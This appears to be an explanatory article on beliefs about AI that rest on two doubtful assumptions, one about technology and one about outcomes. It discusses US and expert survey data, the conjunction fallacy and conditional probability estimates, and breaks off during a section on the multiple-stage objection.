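# Doubly unrealistic optimism about AI: common beliefs and why people hold them

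## What it means for optimism about AI to be doubly unrealistic

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do great good, and they are usually making two forecasts. The first is about what AI will be able to do and by when, and the second is about how people will fare once it can. For example, someone might believe that AI will cure most diseases within ten years and that life will otherwise go on as before. Either forecast could be wrong even if the other is right.

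The claim about diseases and ten years is the belief's *technology assumption*, the part about what AI will be able to do and by when. Its serious backers include Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and said in a 2025 television interview that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. According to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, he reasons that designing a single drug now takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. He can point to DeepMind's AlphaFold model, which predicted the structures of 200 million proteins in one year, when mapping just one could take years. But a drug still has to be tested after it is designed. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where Hassabis applies AlphaFold to medicine,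 still had its cancer drugs in preclinical trials, the stage before tests on people. Ten years is a short time to get from there to curing most diseases.

The *outcome assumption* is that life will otherwise go on as before. It concerns how people will fare as a result. Hassabis does not assume this. He expects "radical abundance", an end to scarcity, and he worries about bad actors misusing AI, about keeping control of more autonomous systems, and about companies competing too hard to put safety first. He also hedges the medical claim. In a post that ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* reproduces, he wrote that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease", and gave no date. So he does not hold the full belief, but a reader might take something close to it from the headline by dropping the "perhaps" and adding the comfortable thought that nothing else need change.

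A belief is *doubly unrealistic* when it depends on both assumptions and each is doubtful on the evidence. The phrase isn't an established technical term in psychology or AI research. Someone who believes only that AI will speed up drug design, and makes no claim about the rest of life, doesn't need the assumption about outcomes, so their belief isn't doubly unrealistic. A belief that depends on both assumptions can't be more probable than the less probable of the two, although people often judge a pair of claims to be more likely than one of them alone (psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy).

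Optimism about AI can also be unrealistic about what would follow if the technology arrived. Suppose AI does cure most diseases by the mid-2030s. It would probably have managed this by doing most of the work of biologists and chemists, faster and better than they do it, and AI that capable could do a great deal else. *We Need to Recognize How Profoundly Different The AGI Future Will Be*, a post on the blog amistrongeryet, rejects the picture of a future "just like today, except everyone can live a fulfilling life in good health", because AI that can do most jobs would also end up making most decisions. The scientist Michael Nielsen argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) that the understanding that brings cures also brings weapons. One of his examples is the research that accidentally made mousepox far deadlier, which raised the fear that a similar change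 could do the same to human smallpox.

A belief is *unrealistic on its own terms* when granting its technology assumption makes its outcome assumption doubtful. This depends on the *conditional probability* of the good outcome, which is how likely that outcome is if the technology assumption is true.

A defender of the belief could reply that narrow tools like AlphaFold might deliver the cures, changing hospitals while leaving offices and parliaments much as they are. That would rescue the outcome assumption, but assuming weaker AI also makes the cures harder to believe in. Nobody has shown that narrow tools could cure most diseases in ten years, and Hassabis's own forecast of cures comes with a forecast of human-level AI in five to ten years.

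The two faults often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose a programmer has good evidence that AI will soon write nearly all the code at her company, and expects her own job to stay exactly as it is. The first half of her belief is reasonable, but if it comes true, her job will probably change, so her belief is unrealistic but not doubly so. In many other beliefs, the technology's success makes the hoped-for outcome more likely. For example, if AI learns to spot tumours earlier, patients are more likely to live longer.

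### Optimism about speed and optimism about consequences

People use the word "optimism" for both halves of such beliefs, and they misunderstand each other as a result. The Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström (2024) distinguishes the two senses in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*. He notes that some people reserve "techno-optimism" for the expectation that technology will develop rapidly, and "techno-pessimism" for the expectation that it will slow down or stop. Optimism in this sense concerns the technology assumption. Häggström instead uses optimism and pessimism for expectations about whether the consequences will be good or bad, which is the subject of the outcome assumption.

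A person may well have one kind of optimism without the other. Hassabis expects fast progress and, despite his worries, mostly good results. Häggström also expects fast progress but fears the results. In a later essay, *The overlooked divide in the AI debate* (2026), he places himself among the critics who find AI dangerous because it is rapidly becoming too intelligent. He is most concerned about *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, takes a similar position. It argues for a ban on superintelligence and denies that this fear comes from general pessimism about people or technology.

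Häggström contrasts his own camp with critics who find AI dangerous because it is not intelligent enough. These critics point to biased decisions about loans and jobs and to chatbots' false statements, and they rarely take rapid progress seriously. A third group expects AI to spread slowly and the results to be manageable. The best-known statement of this view, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that concern for safety will delay the use of advanced AI, perhaps for decades. It also argues that people can contain the risks by controlling AI systems, even without *alignment*, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures, disputes both claims.

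| | People fare well | People fare badly |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advances fast** | AI ends disease and scarcity within about a decade (Hassabis, in CBS News) | AI soon becomes too capable for people to control (Häggström) |
| **AI advances slowly** | AI spreads over decades, and people keep control of it (*AI as Normal Technology*, which AI Futures disputes) | AI stays error-prone and biased, and institutions rely on it anyway (the other camp that Häggström describes) |

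Doubly unrealistic beliefs about AI curing disease sit in the top left cell, but a belief in that cell can also have good evidence behind it. Calling the technology assumption "optimistic" means only that people who hold it expect a lot from AI soon. People in the top right cell expect the same but consider it bad news, so evidence about one half of a belief may not affect the other half. When a laboratory releases a much more capable model, the top row becomes more credible, but the release alone is not evidence for the top left cell over the top right.

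### What makes optimism unrealistic

The outcome alone doesn't show whether an optimist was unrealistic. Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017), in *What is unrealistic optimism?*, illustrate this with a die. Liam thinks he has a one-in-two chance of throwing a six, and he throws one. His estimate was still wrong, because the chance was one in six. If he had said flatly "I will throw a six", his prediction would have been true, but only by luck. Jefferson and colleagues therefore distinguish false beliefs from irrational ones, which people form without enough evidence or keep despite evidence against them, and a belief can have either fault without the other.

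Likewise, if AI does cure most diseases by 2036, someone who was certain of this in 2026 will have been right, but may still have had no good grounds for certainty. The outcome alone would not show that someone who gave it one chance in twenty had made a mistake. *Unrealistic optimism* therefore means expecting better than the evidence warrants, and no particular probability marks where it begins. Häggström earlier used "optimism" to mean a departure from what the evidence justifies, and he points out that someone who puts the chance of a good future at 99 per cent is not automatically an optimist in that sense, because the evidence might justify that figure.

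*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (Shepperd, Klein and colleagues, 2013), a review of three decades of research, further divides unrealistic optimism into absolute and comparative forms, and divides each form by whether a study detects it in individuals or only in a group. *Absolute* unrealistic optimism is an expectation rosier than an objective standard, such as an actuary's estimate of a person's risk. *Comparative* unrealistic optimism is expecting, without good reason, to do better than similar people. A person can be optimistic in the comparative sense but pessimistic in the absolute sense. Jefferson and colleagues give the example of a woman who believes she is less likely than other women to get breast cancer but overestimates her actual risk.

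An accountant who thinks AI will ruin most accountants but spare her may be making the comparative error. The belief that AI will make everyone prosperous can only involve the absolute error, because it doesn't compare anyone with anyone else. That belief is therefore unaffected by the doubts about comparative optimism, the evidence for which is disputed. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that controlled for statistical artefacts and found no sign of it.

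Absolute optimism about AI is hard to judge because there are no statistics on how superintelligence turns out. Jefferson and colleagues concede that objective likelihoods are hard to come by even for ordinary life events, and that the same prediction can count as optimistic, realistic or pessimistic depending on the criterion. They think it is easier to show that the evidence a person had does not support the prediction. That standard is workable for AI too, but people disagree about which evidence counts. Someone who takes the *outside view*, estimating from how similar cases turned out, will note that new jobs appeared after earlier machines replaced labour. amistrongeryet calls these false analogies. A rocket that reaches 99 per cent of orbital velocity falls back to Earth, but a slightly more powerful one can explore the solar system. Similarly, machines that replaced some jobs may be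 a poor guide to machines that can do all of them. Anyone who calls a belief about AI unrealistic should therefore say which evidence they are judging it by.

The word also does not explain how the person came to hold the belief. One possible cause is *wishful thinking*, which is judging something more likely because one wants it to be true. Another is missing or misleading information, in which case a bad headline, for example, may be at fault rather than the reader.

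Some statements that sound unrealistically optimistic may not be beliefs. Jefferson and colleagues discuss the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who reads many of them as hopes or "can do" attitudes. A person can reasonably hope for something unlikely, because hoping only requires thinking it good and possible. Jefferson and colleagues reply that people act on these statements much as they act on beliefs, for instance by going without health insurance because they don't expect to fall seriously ill. By the same test, someone who says AI will bring abundance may only be hoping if she keeps saving for old age, but probably believes it if she stops.

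Optimists have a better defence when believing in an outcome helps to bring it about. Jefferson and colleagues imagine a man who puts his risk of a heart attack at 30 per cent when it is really 60. His optimism lowers his stress, which reduces the risk to 50 per cent, but his estimate is still too low. For AI, Häggström thinks this effect is strongest where the outcome depends on trust. A company or country that believes its rivals will never hold back from building a dangerous system has less reason to hold back itself, so undue pessimism about restraint can be self-fulfilling. He thinks the effect is much weaker in technical research, where he expects people to keep working on a fascinating problem even if they think their chances are poor. An optimist about cooperation can therefore claim that her optimism improves the odds, though she may still overestimate them, as the man in the example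 does.

### Three beliefs to test

Three common beliefs have this two-part structure, and each needs to be tested separately. One is that AI will soon end disease and scarcity. The technology assumption is that AI will produce cures and make production very cheap. The outcome assumption is that the cures and goods will reach people, and that the knowledge behind them will not cause comparable harm.

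Another optimistic belief is that AI will do all the work and everyone will prosper. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* suggests that AI could at some point be retraining faster than people can, which would undercut the usual reassurance that people whose jobs disappear move into new ones. amistrongeryet is hopeful that robots could supply the labour, materials and energy for production, and expects universal abundance if people choose to share the wealth. But the same change weakens the pressure to share. Until now, even the richest plutocrat has needed cooks and mechanics, and even the harshest dictator has needed loyal bodyguards. If machines do all the work, that dependence ends, so the technology assumption removes one reason to believe the outcome assumption.

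The last of the three is that AI will surpass people and stay under control. It assumes that the technology will be superintelligence, and many people base its assumption about the outcome on alignment. Häggström distinguishes the hope that researchers will solve the technical problem from the hope that humanity will decide together not to build an AI that might wipe it out. He reads the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner as optimistic about the first and extremely pessimistic about the second. He considers that combination very dangerous because it leads to recommending a race that is safe only if a technical solution arrives in time. Nielsen doubts that even the technical solution would be enough, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its user enormous power, and the user might be a dictator or a doomsday cult.

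## Who holds optimistic beliefs about AI, and how to read the surveys

Most Americans are not optimistic about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys of US adults, and in every one more people took a negative view than a positive one. When Pew asked in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac University asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55 per cent said harm and 34 per cent said good. In Gallup's survey, 9 per cent chose the positive answer. The other two surveys were by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos.

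Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults concerned about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has barely moved since. But among adults under 30 it kept rising, from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026. Gallup (2026) instead found that attitudes improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, though the decline was again largest among young adults.

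People with higher incomes are more often optimistic about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 35 per cent of adults were very or somewhat excited about AI, compared with 52 per cent in households earning over $200,000 a year and 29 per cent in those earning under $50,000. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were much more excited than people who said they knew hardly anything (44 per cent against 12). They were also slightly more concerned, so people who know about AI, or think they do, seem to have stronger feelings of both kinds. Views also differ by party. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 51 per cent of Republicans called AI good for society, while 63 per cent of Democrats called it bad.

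Many of the pessimists still expect a lot from AI. In Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, a March 2026 poll, 53 per cent of registered voters thought AI would change the way people live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43 per cent in 2023. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, but that on balance they expect it to create more problems than it solves. In an online poll reported in Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026), people who expected AI to speed up economic growth outnumbered those who didn't by 10 percentage points, but people who didn't expect it to create more jobs outnumbered those who did by 30 points.

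So a good part of the public seems to accept a weak version of the technology assumption and to doubt the outcome assumption. The version is weak because changing life "a lot" falls far short of curing most diseases or doing all the work. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will be bad for society may have no opinion about superintelligence.

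### How the wording changes the answers

Americans look far more hopeful in the October ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, where 42 per cent called AI good for society, than in Pew's June survey, where 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. Pew asked about feelings and offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37 per cent chose. In the ABC poll, nearly everyone chose good or bad. Many of the 42 per cent probably have mixed feelings and lean slightly towards "good", since only 2 per cent of adults called AI "extremely" good for society, while 17 per cent called it extremely bad. Both results can be accurate, but neither measures the share of Americans who are optimists.

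Leaving out a "not sure" option has a similar effect. In Pew's June survey, 5 per cent of adults expected AI to lead to more jobs over the next 20 years, 71 per cent expected fewer, and 14 per cent weren't sure. A May poll by CBS News (2026) had no "not sure" option, and 18 per cent expected more jobs, 65 per cent fewer, and 17 per cent no effect. Some of the extra job optimists might have said "not sure" if they could. The missing option may not explain the whole difference, because CBS also set no date and its pollster, YouGov, uses a different kind of panel.

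All five of Roser's surveys used probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random, by dialling random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. He left out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a random panel, 3 per cent did. A very large sample doesn't fix this, because asking more people in the same way leaves the bias in place. Small groups of enthusiasts are especially hard to measure with opt-in panels, since a few per cent of careless answers can double their apparent size.

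People can worry about something they think unlikely, as they do about house fires, so concern about a risk from AI doesn't show that they think it likely. Roser cites a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and he concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. In the ABC poll, 33 per cent said there was a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. The two figures are compatible, and neither gives the probability that a typical person would put on extinction.

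### Experts, researchers and executives

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of US adults. Experts may know more about AI, but they may also have a stake in the field.

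They tend to expect faster progress as well. Portfolio also describes results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects forecasts about AI. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71 per cent of the questions. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10 per cent. The heads of the leading AI laboratories expect considerably more progress than the median expert, which is a reason not to treat a forecast like Hassabis's as the view of "the experts". This difference doesn't show whether executives also expect better outcomes for people.

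The fullest record of what AI researchers think is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Told to assume that such machines would exist at some point, the researchers also divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Sixty-eight per cent rated good outcomes as more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these net optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

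A researcher who puts 60 per cent on good outcomes and 10 per cent on extinction counts as an optimist in the survey, but she isn't assuming that things will turn out well, and she probably wouldn't act as if the problem were already solved.

AI Impacts published the next round in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers surveyed had answered in December 2024, before nearly two years of fast progress. According to Portfolio, they had brought the 50 per cent date forward to 2042. On the general question about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the average was 18.3 per cent. These researchers had become more optimistic about the speed of progress but more worried about one of its possible consequences.

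The date in a claim like "experts expect this by 2042" depends heavily on the question the experts were asked. AI Impacts got a 50 per cent date of 2042 when it asked about automating every task, but 2098 when it asked about automating every occupation, and nobody has a good explanation for the 56-year difference. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that the answer format also had a large effect. Researchers who were given a probability and asked when machines that could do every task would be that likely to exist put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away.

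Only 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the survey's organisers think it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it recruits from. Grace and colleagues also concede that being an expert in AI research doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey, while the leader of the series argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. The results seem good enough to show that researchers disagree widely and that many take very bad outcomes seriously, but not to settle whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer 5 per cent or 20.

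Other surveys of experts give different impressions, partly because their questions and respondents differ. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. A researcher could give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks over several rounds and judged that 18 had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. That sounds far gloomier than Pew's experts, but the study's examples of catastrophe included a financial loss of over $100 billion, which a country could suffer while still gaining from AI overall.

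The newest figures come from an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that, of the 103 AI researchers polled, 48.5 per cent expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good and about 29 per cent expected it to be bad. With so few people, chance alone could move the first figure by about ten points either way.

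The public polls here all cover the same country, so they can't show whether optimism is as rare elsewhere. Among AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. This doesn't show whether the researchers educated in Asia also expect a better result.

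### Good for me, bad for society

People are often more hopeful about what AI will do for them than for society. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 50 per cent called AI good for them personally and 42 per cent called it good for society. Fox News found a wider gap a year earlier. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports that 50 per cent of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37 per cent called it good for society. The table compares the ABC poll with two others from 2026, Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) and Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*.

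| Poll | Effect on | Good (%) | Bad (%) | Mixed, no difference or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH | Society | 42 | 57 | 1 |
| | Oneself | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| Pew Research Center, February | Society | 16 | 40 | 44 |
| | Oneself | 23 | 31 | 46 |
| Fox News, April | People's daily lives | 33 | 38 | 28 |
| | One's own life | 26 | 30 | 43 |

The gap between ratings for society and for oneself doesn't necessarily show comparative optimism, because society isn't a similar person to compare oneself with. Someone could think that AI will damage elections and schools and still expect most individuals, herself included, to get by. In an October 2025 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 48.6 per cent of adults saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 per cent saw it as that risky for the average American. Respondents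 were not rating themselves in either case, so at least some of the gap between society and self may have nothing to do with favouring oneself.

The Fox poll is closer to a fair comparison because it compares voters' own lives with other people's daily lives, and the gap nearly disappears. "Hurts" led "helps" by 5 points for people's daily lives and by 4 points for voters' own. Fewer voters said AI helped them than said it helped people generally. They were less negative about their own lives mainly because 43 per cent thought AI made no difference to them.

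The contrast is much stronger for jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but 69 per cent of employed people were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Workers were no more hopeful than other adults about jobs in general, as 71 per cent of white-collar and 73 per cent of blue-collar workers expected fewer opportunities.

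These workers may be right. If AI eliminated one job in ten, nine workers in ten could correctly expect both that there would be fewer jobs and that they would keep their own. They would be too optimistic as a group only if AI eliminated many more jobs than that, and even then the poll couldn't show which of them had misjudged their own position. Some workers may rate their own prospects higher out of wishful thinking, but a plumber may do so because chatbots can't fix pipes. This confidence is also shrinking, as the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent in March 2026.

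### How many people hold both views

Polls usually publish the answers to each question separately, but it is still possible to work out the smallest share of people who must hold two views at once. In the ABC poll 50 per cent said AI was good for them and 57 per cent said it was bad for society. Imagine 100 respondents. Fifty raise a hand for the first view and 57 for the second, which makes 107 hands, so at least 7 people must have raised a hand twice. In general, if A per cent hold one view and B per cent hold the other, then

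$$\text{share holding both} \ge A + B - 100,$$

and the share can't be larger than the smaller of A and B. So between 7 and 50 per cent of Americans think AI is good for them and bad for society. That is a wide range, and the lower end is itself approximate. Ipsos interviewed 2,545 people, so each figure could be off by about two points, and the true minimum might be 3 per cent.

The minimum overlap is more useful when both views are common. Among Quinnipiac's employed respondents, at least 40 per cent (69 + 71 − 100) expected fewer jobs but did not worry much about their own. In Pew's February survey, 23 per cent expected a positive effect on themselves and 40 per cent a negative effect on society. These add up to only 63, so it is possible that nobody held both views. Middle answers record mixed feelings more accurately, but they leave fewer people at either end, which makes it harder to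 tell how many hold a given pair of views.

The same reasoning limits how many people can hold doubly optimistic beliefs. Only 16 per cent of Pew's respondents expected AI's effect on society to be positive over the next 20 years, so on Pew's wording no more than 16 per cent can expect both astonishing technology and a positive effect on society. On the ABC poll's wording, the limit would be 42 per cent. Neither figure shows how many people actually hold such a belief, or whether those who do have good reasons for it.

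No question in these surveys directly combines a technology assumption with an outcome assumption. Grace and colleagues come close, because they asked researchers when machines would surpass people and then how good the result would be, assuming this happened "at some point". The second question gave no date, so a researcher who expected a good result if the machines arrived in 2080 and a bad one if they arrived in 2030 would give an answer that blended the two. The 68 per cent of researchers who were net optimists is a share of people, not the probability of a good outcome, so it would also be a mistake to multiply it by the 50 per cent chance of such machines by 2047.

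One question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ties an outcome to the speed of AI progress. Its experts gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress was rapid. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. Because the first answer is a probability and the second is a count, comparing them doesn't show how much difference rapid progress would make. But pollsters could ask the public a similar question, such as whether most people would be better off if AI could do nearly all paid work by 2040.

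## How to split a belief into its two assumptions and estimate both

Pollsters rarely ask people how well things would turn out if AI did what they expect of it, but anyone can ask this about their own beliefs. Start by giving the belief a date and a result that someone could measure. Then write the technology assumption (T) and the outcome assumption (O) as separate sentences, and estimate the probability of T. Next, suppose that T has come true, and estimate the probability of O in that world. Multiplying the two estimates gives the probability of the whole belief:

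$$P(T \text{ and } O) = P(T) \times P(O \mid T)$$

The upright bar means "given", so the last term is the conditional probability of O.

Suppose a parent believes that AI will soon teach the nation's children and that the children will learn far more. Nobody could show this to be wrong, because "soon" and "far more" could mean almost anything. A testable version of T is that by the end of 2035 AI systems will give more than half of all secondary school lessons in her country. For O, she might say that sixteen-year-olds in 2035 will get a higher average mark than those of 2025 on the same maths test, taken without AI. She can use another measure of learning, but she should choose it before she estimates anything, or she could later count almost any result as a success. Small differences in wording also matter, as they did when AI Impacts asked researchers about automating tasks and then about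 automating occupations.

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, if the parent gives T a probability of 0.4, and O a probability of 0.5 assuming T is true, her belief has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

But she might estimate O while picturing today's schools, with teachers in charge and AI used like a very good textbook. She thinks marks would almost certainly go up in such schools, so she gives O a probability of 0.9 and gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, nearly twice as much. The central mistake in judging two-part beliefs is to assume a great change for the first estimate and then leave it out of the second, as she did here.

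Her 0.9 may be a good estimate for a world in which AI does not take over most lessons. If so, the four possible results have these probabilities:

| | Marks rise | Marks don't rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI gives most lessons** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **AI doesn't give most lessons** | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | 0.74 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

So marks will probably rise, but mostly in the futures where her forecast about AI is wrong. She can be right to be hopeful about schools in general and still hold an improbable belief about what AI will do for them. Multiplying 0.4 by the overall 0.74 would also be a mistake, because 0.74 covers both the futures where her forecast is right and those where it is wrong.

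Both estimates are worth keeping along with their product. A belief with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.21 also has a product of about 0.2, but only its outcome assumption is doubtful, so it isn't doubly unrealistic.

### Granting the technology assumption

To grant T fully, the parent has to work out what else would be true if T were true. An AI that could give most lessons would have to notice when a bored thirteen-year-old had misunderstood fractions, and explain them another way. It could also do his homework, and perhaps many of the jobs he is studying for, so he might see less reason to practise. On the other hand, every pupil would have something like a private tutor. An estimate of 0.5 might balance these considerations fairly, whereas 0.9 leaves out the possibility that he would see less reason to practise.

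She can check whether she has assumed T by describing an ordinary Tuesday in 2035, including who is in the classroom and what the pupils do after school. If the description would also fit a Tuesday this year, she is still estimating O for today's world.

Granting an earlier assumption can also make a later one more likely. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) discusses his estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people when they die, in the hope that someone can later revive them, possibly by simulating their brains on a computer. He thought it fairly unlikely that the simulation would cost too much, because a world that had overcome the earlier obstacles would very probably have cheap, powerful computers.

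So T can raise or lower the chance of O, and a person has to argue for the direction in each case from T's likely effects, not from a general faith in progress. Suppose T is that AI will forecast dangerous floods a week ahead, and O is that fewer people will die in floods. T raises the chance of O, because people will have time to leave. Now suppose T is that AI will imitate anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording, and O is that telephone fraud will be no more common than today. T lowers the chance of O, because it gives fraudsters a tool they need. Someone could dispute either argument. People might build more houses on flood plains if they trusted the warnings, and banks might stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

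### Why a complete story seems more likely than its parts

People are bad at judging the whole belief at once. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They attributed this error, called the conjunction fallacy, to people judging how closely Linda resembled each type of person, and she resembled a feminist.

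The fallacy also occurs when the two parts of a belief are linked as cause and effect, as they usually are in beliefs about AI. In another experiment, 58 per cent of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the figure fell to 29 per cent. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have caused much of the error.

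Professional forecasters made the same kind of mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding a second event can't make a forecast more likely to come true, but the forecasters rated the combination more than three times as likely. They also gave a higher probability to a 30 per cent drop in American oil consumption when the question included a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36 per cent against 0.22).

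Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability that both will happen. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. A story in which AI makes energy almost free and poverty then disappears may have the same effect. A reader sees how easily the second event could follow from the first, and doesn't allow enough for the chance that the first event, T, never happens. The parent in the example made a different mistake by forgetting T when she estimated O.

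Other psychologists think the experiments exaggerate the problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (1999) that people often take "probable" to mean something like "plausible" or "credible", in which case choosing the feminist bank teller isn't an error. When they asked 18 students to put "probability" in the Linda problem into other words, only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In the versions where people ranked statements by probability, 82 to 88 per cent broke the rule. But when they described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, nobody in one group of 20 broke it, and only 3 of 23 did in another.

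Counting works less well when people don't see both statements. Kahneman and Hertwig tested their disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a single description. In the first experiment, the average was about 25 for "bank tellers" and 40 for "bank tellers and feminists". Hertwig suspected that some people read the second description as meaning everyone in either category. With clearer wording, the effect disappeared in one experiment but not in the other two, and Kahneman and Hertwig never agreed on why.

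A much larger replication, with 1,032 participants, supports Kahneman on Linda (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). Estimates averaged 9.9 for bank tellers and 18.8 for bank tellers and feminists, and the clearer wording made no real difference. But the study found no such effect for a second character, James, whom people judged as a possible Republican and artist. The fallacy is real but depends on the case. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to produce it, so their percentages don't show how common it is in everyday life.

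The experiment with the forecasters also stands up fairly well to these criticisms. Its participants chose from a scale of percentages, so they were less likely to be rating plausibility. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay that applies the result to futurists' detailed predictions, points out that each group saw only one statement. The first group therefore had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". Someone reading a hopeful article about AI is in much the same position as the second group, because she sees the full story without the bare claim beside it.

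Whatever causes the fallacy, estimating the parts separately and counting cases both reduce it. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. This fell to 31 per cent when the students first estimated how many men were over 55, and to 25 per cent when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages. With both changes it was 11 per cent. The parent can do the same by imagining 100 possible futures, with AI giving most of the lessons in 40 of them and marks rising in 20 of those 40.

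### The multiple-stage objection

Splitting a belief can also make it look too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver divided the contest into six stages and gave Trump at most an even chance of getting through each. Six even chances multiply to just under 2 per cent. By late March 2016 Trump had got through the first four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of getting through the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent.

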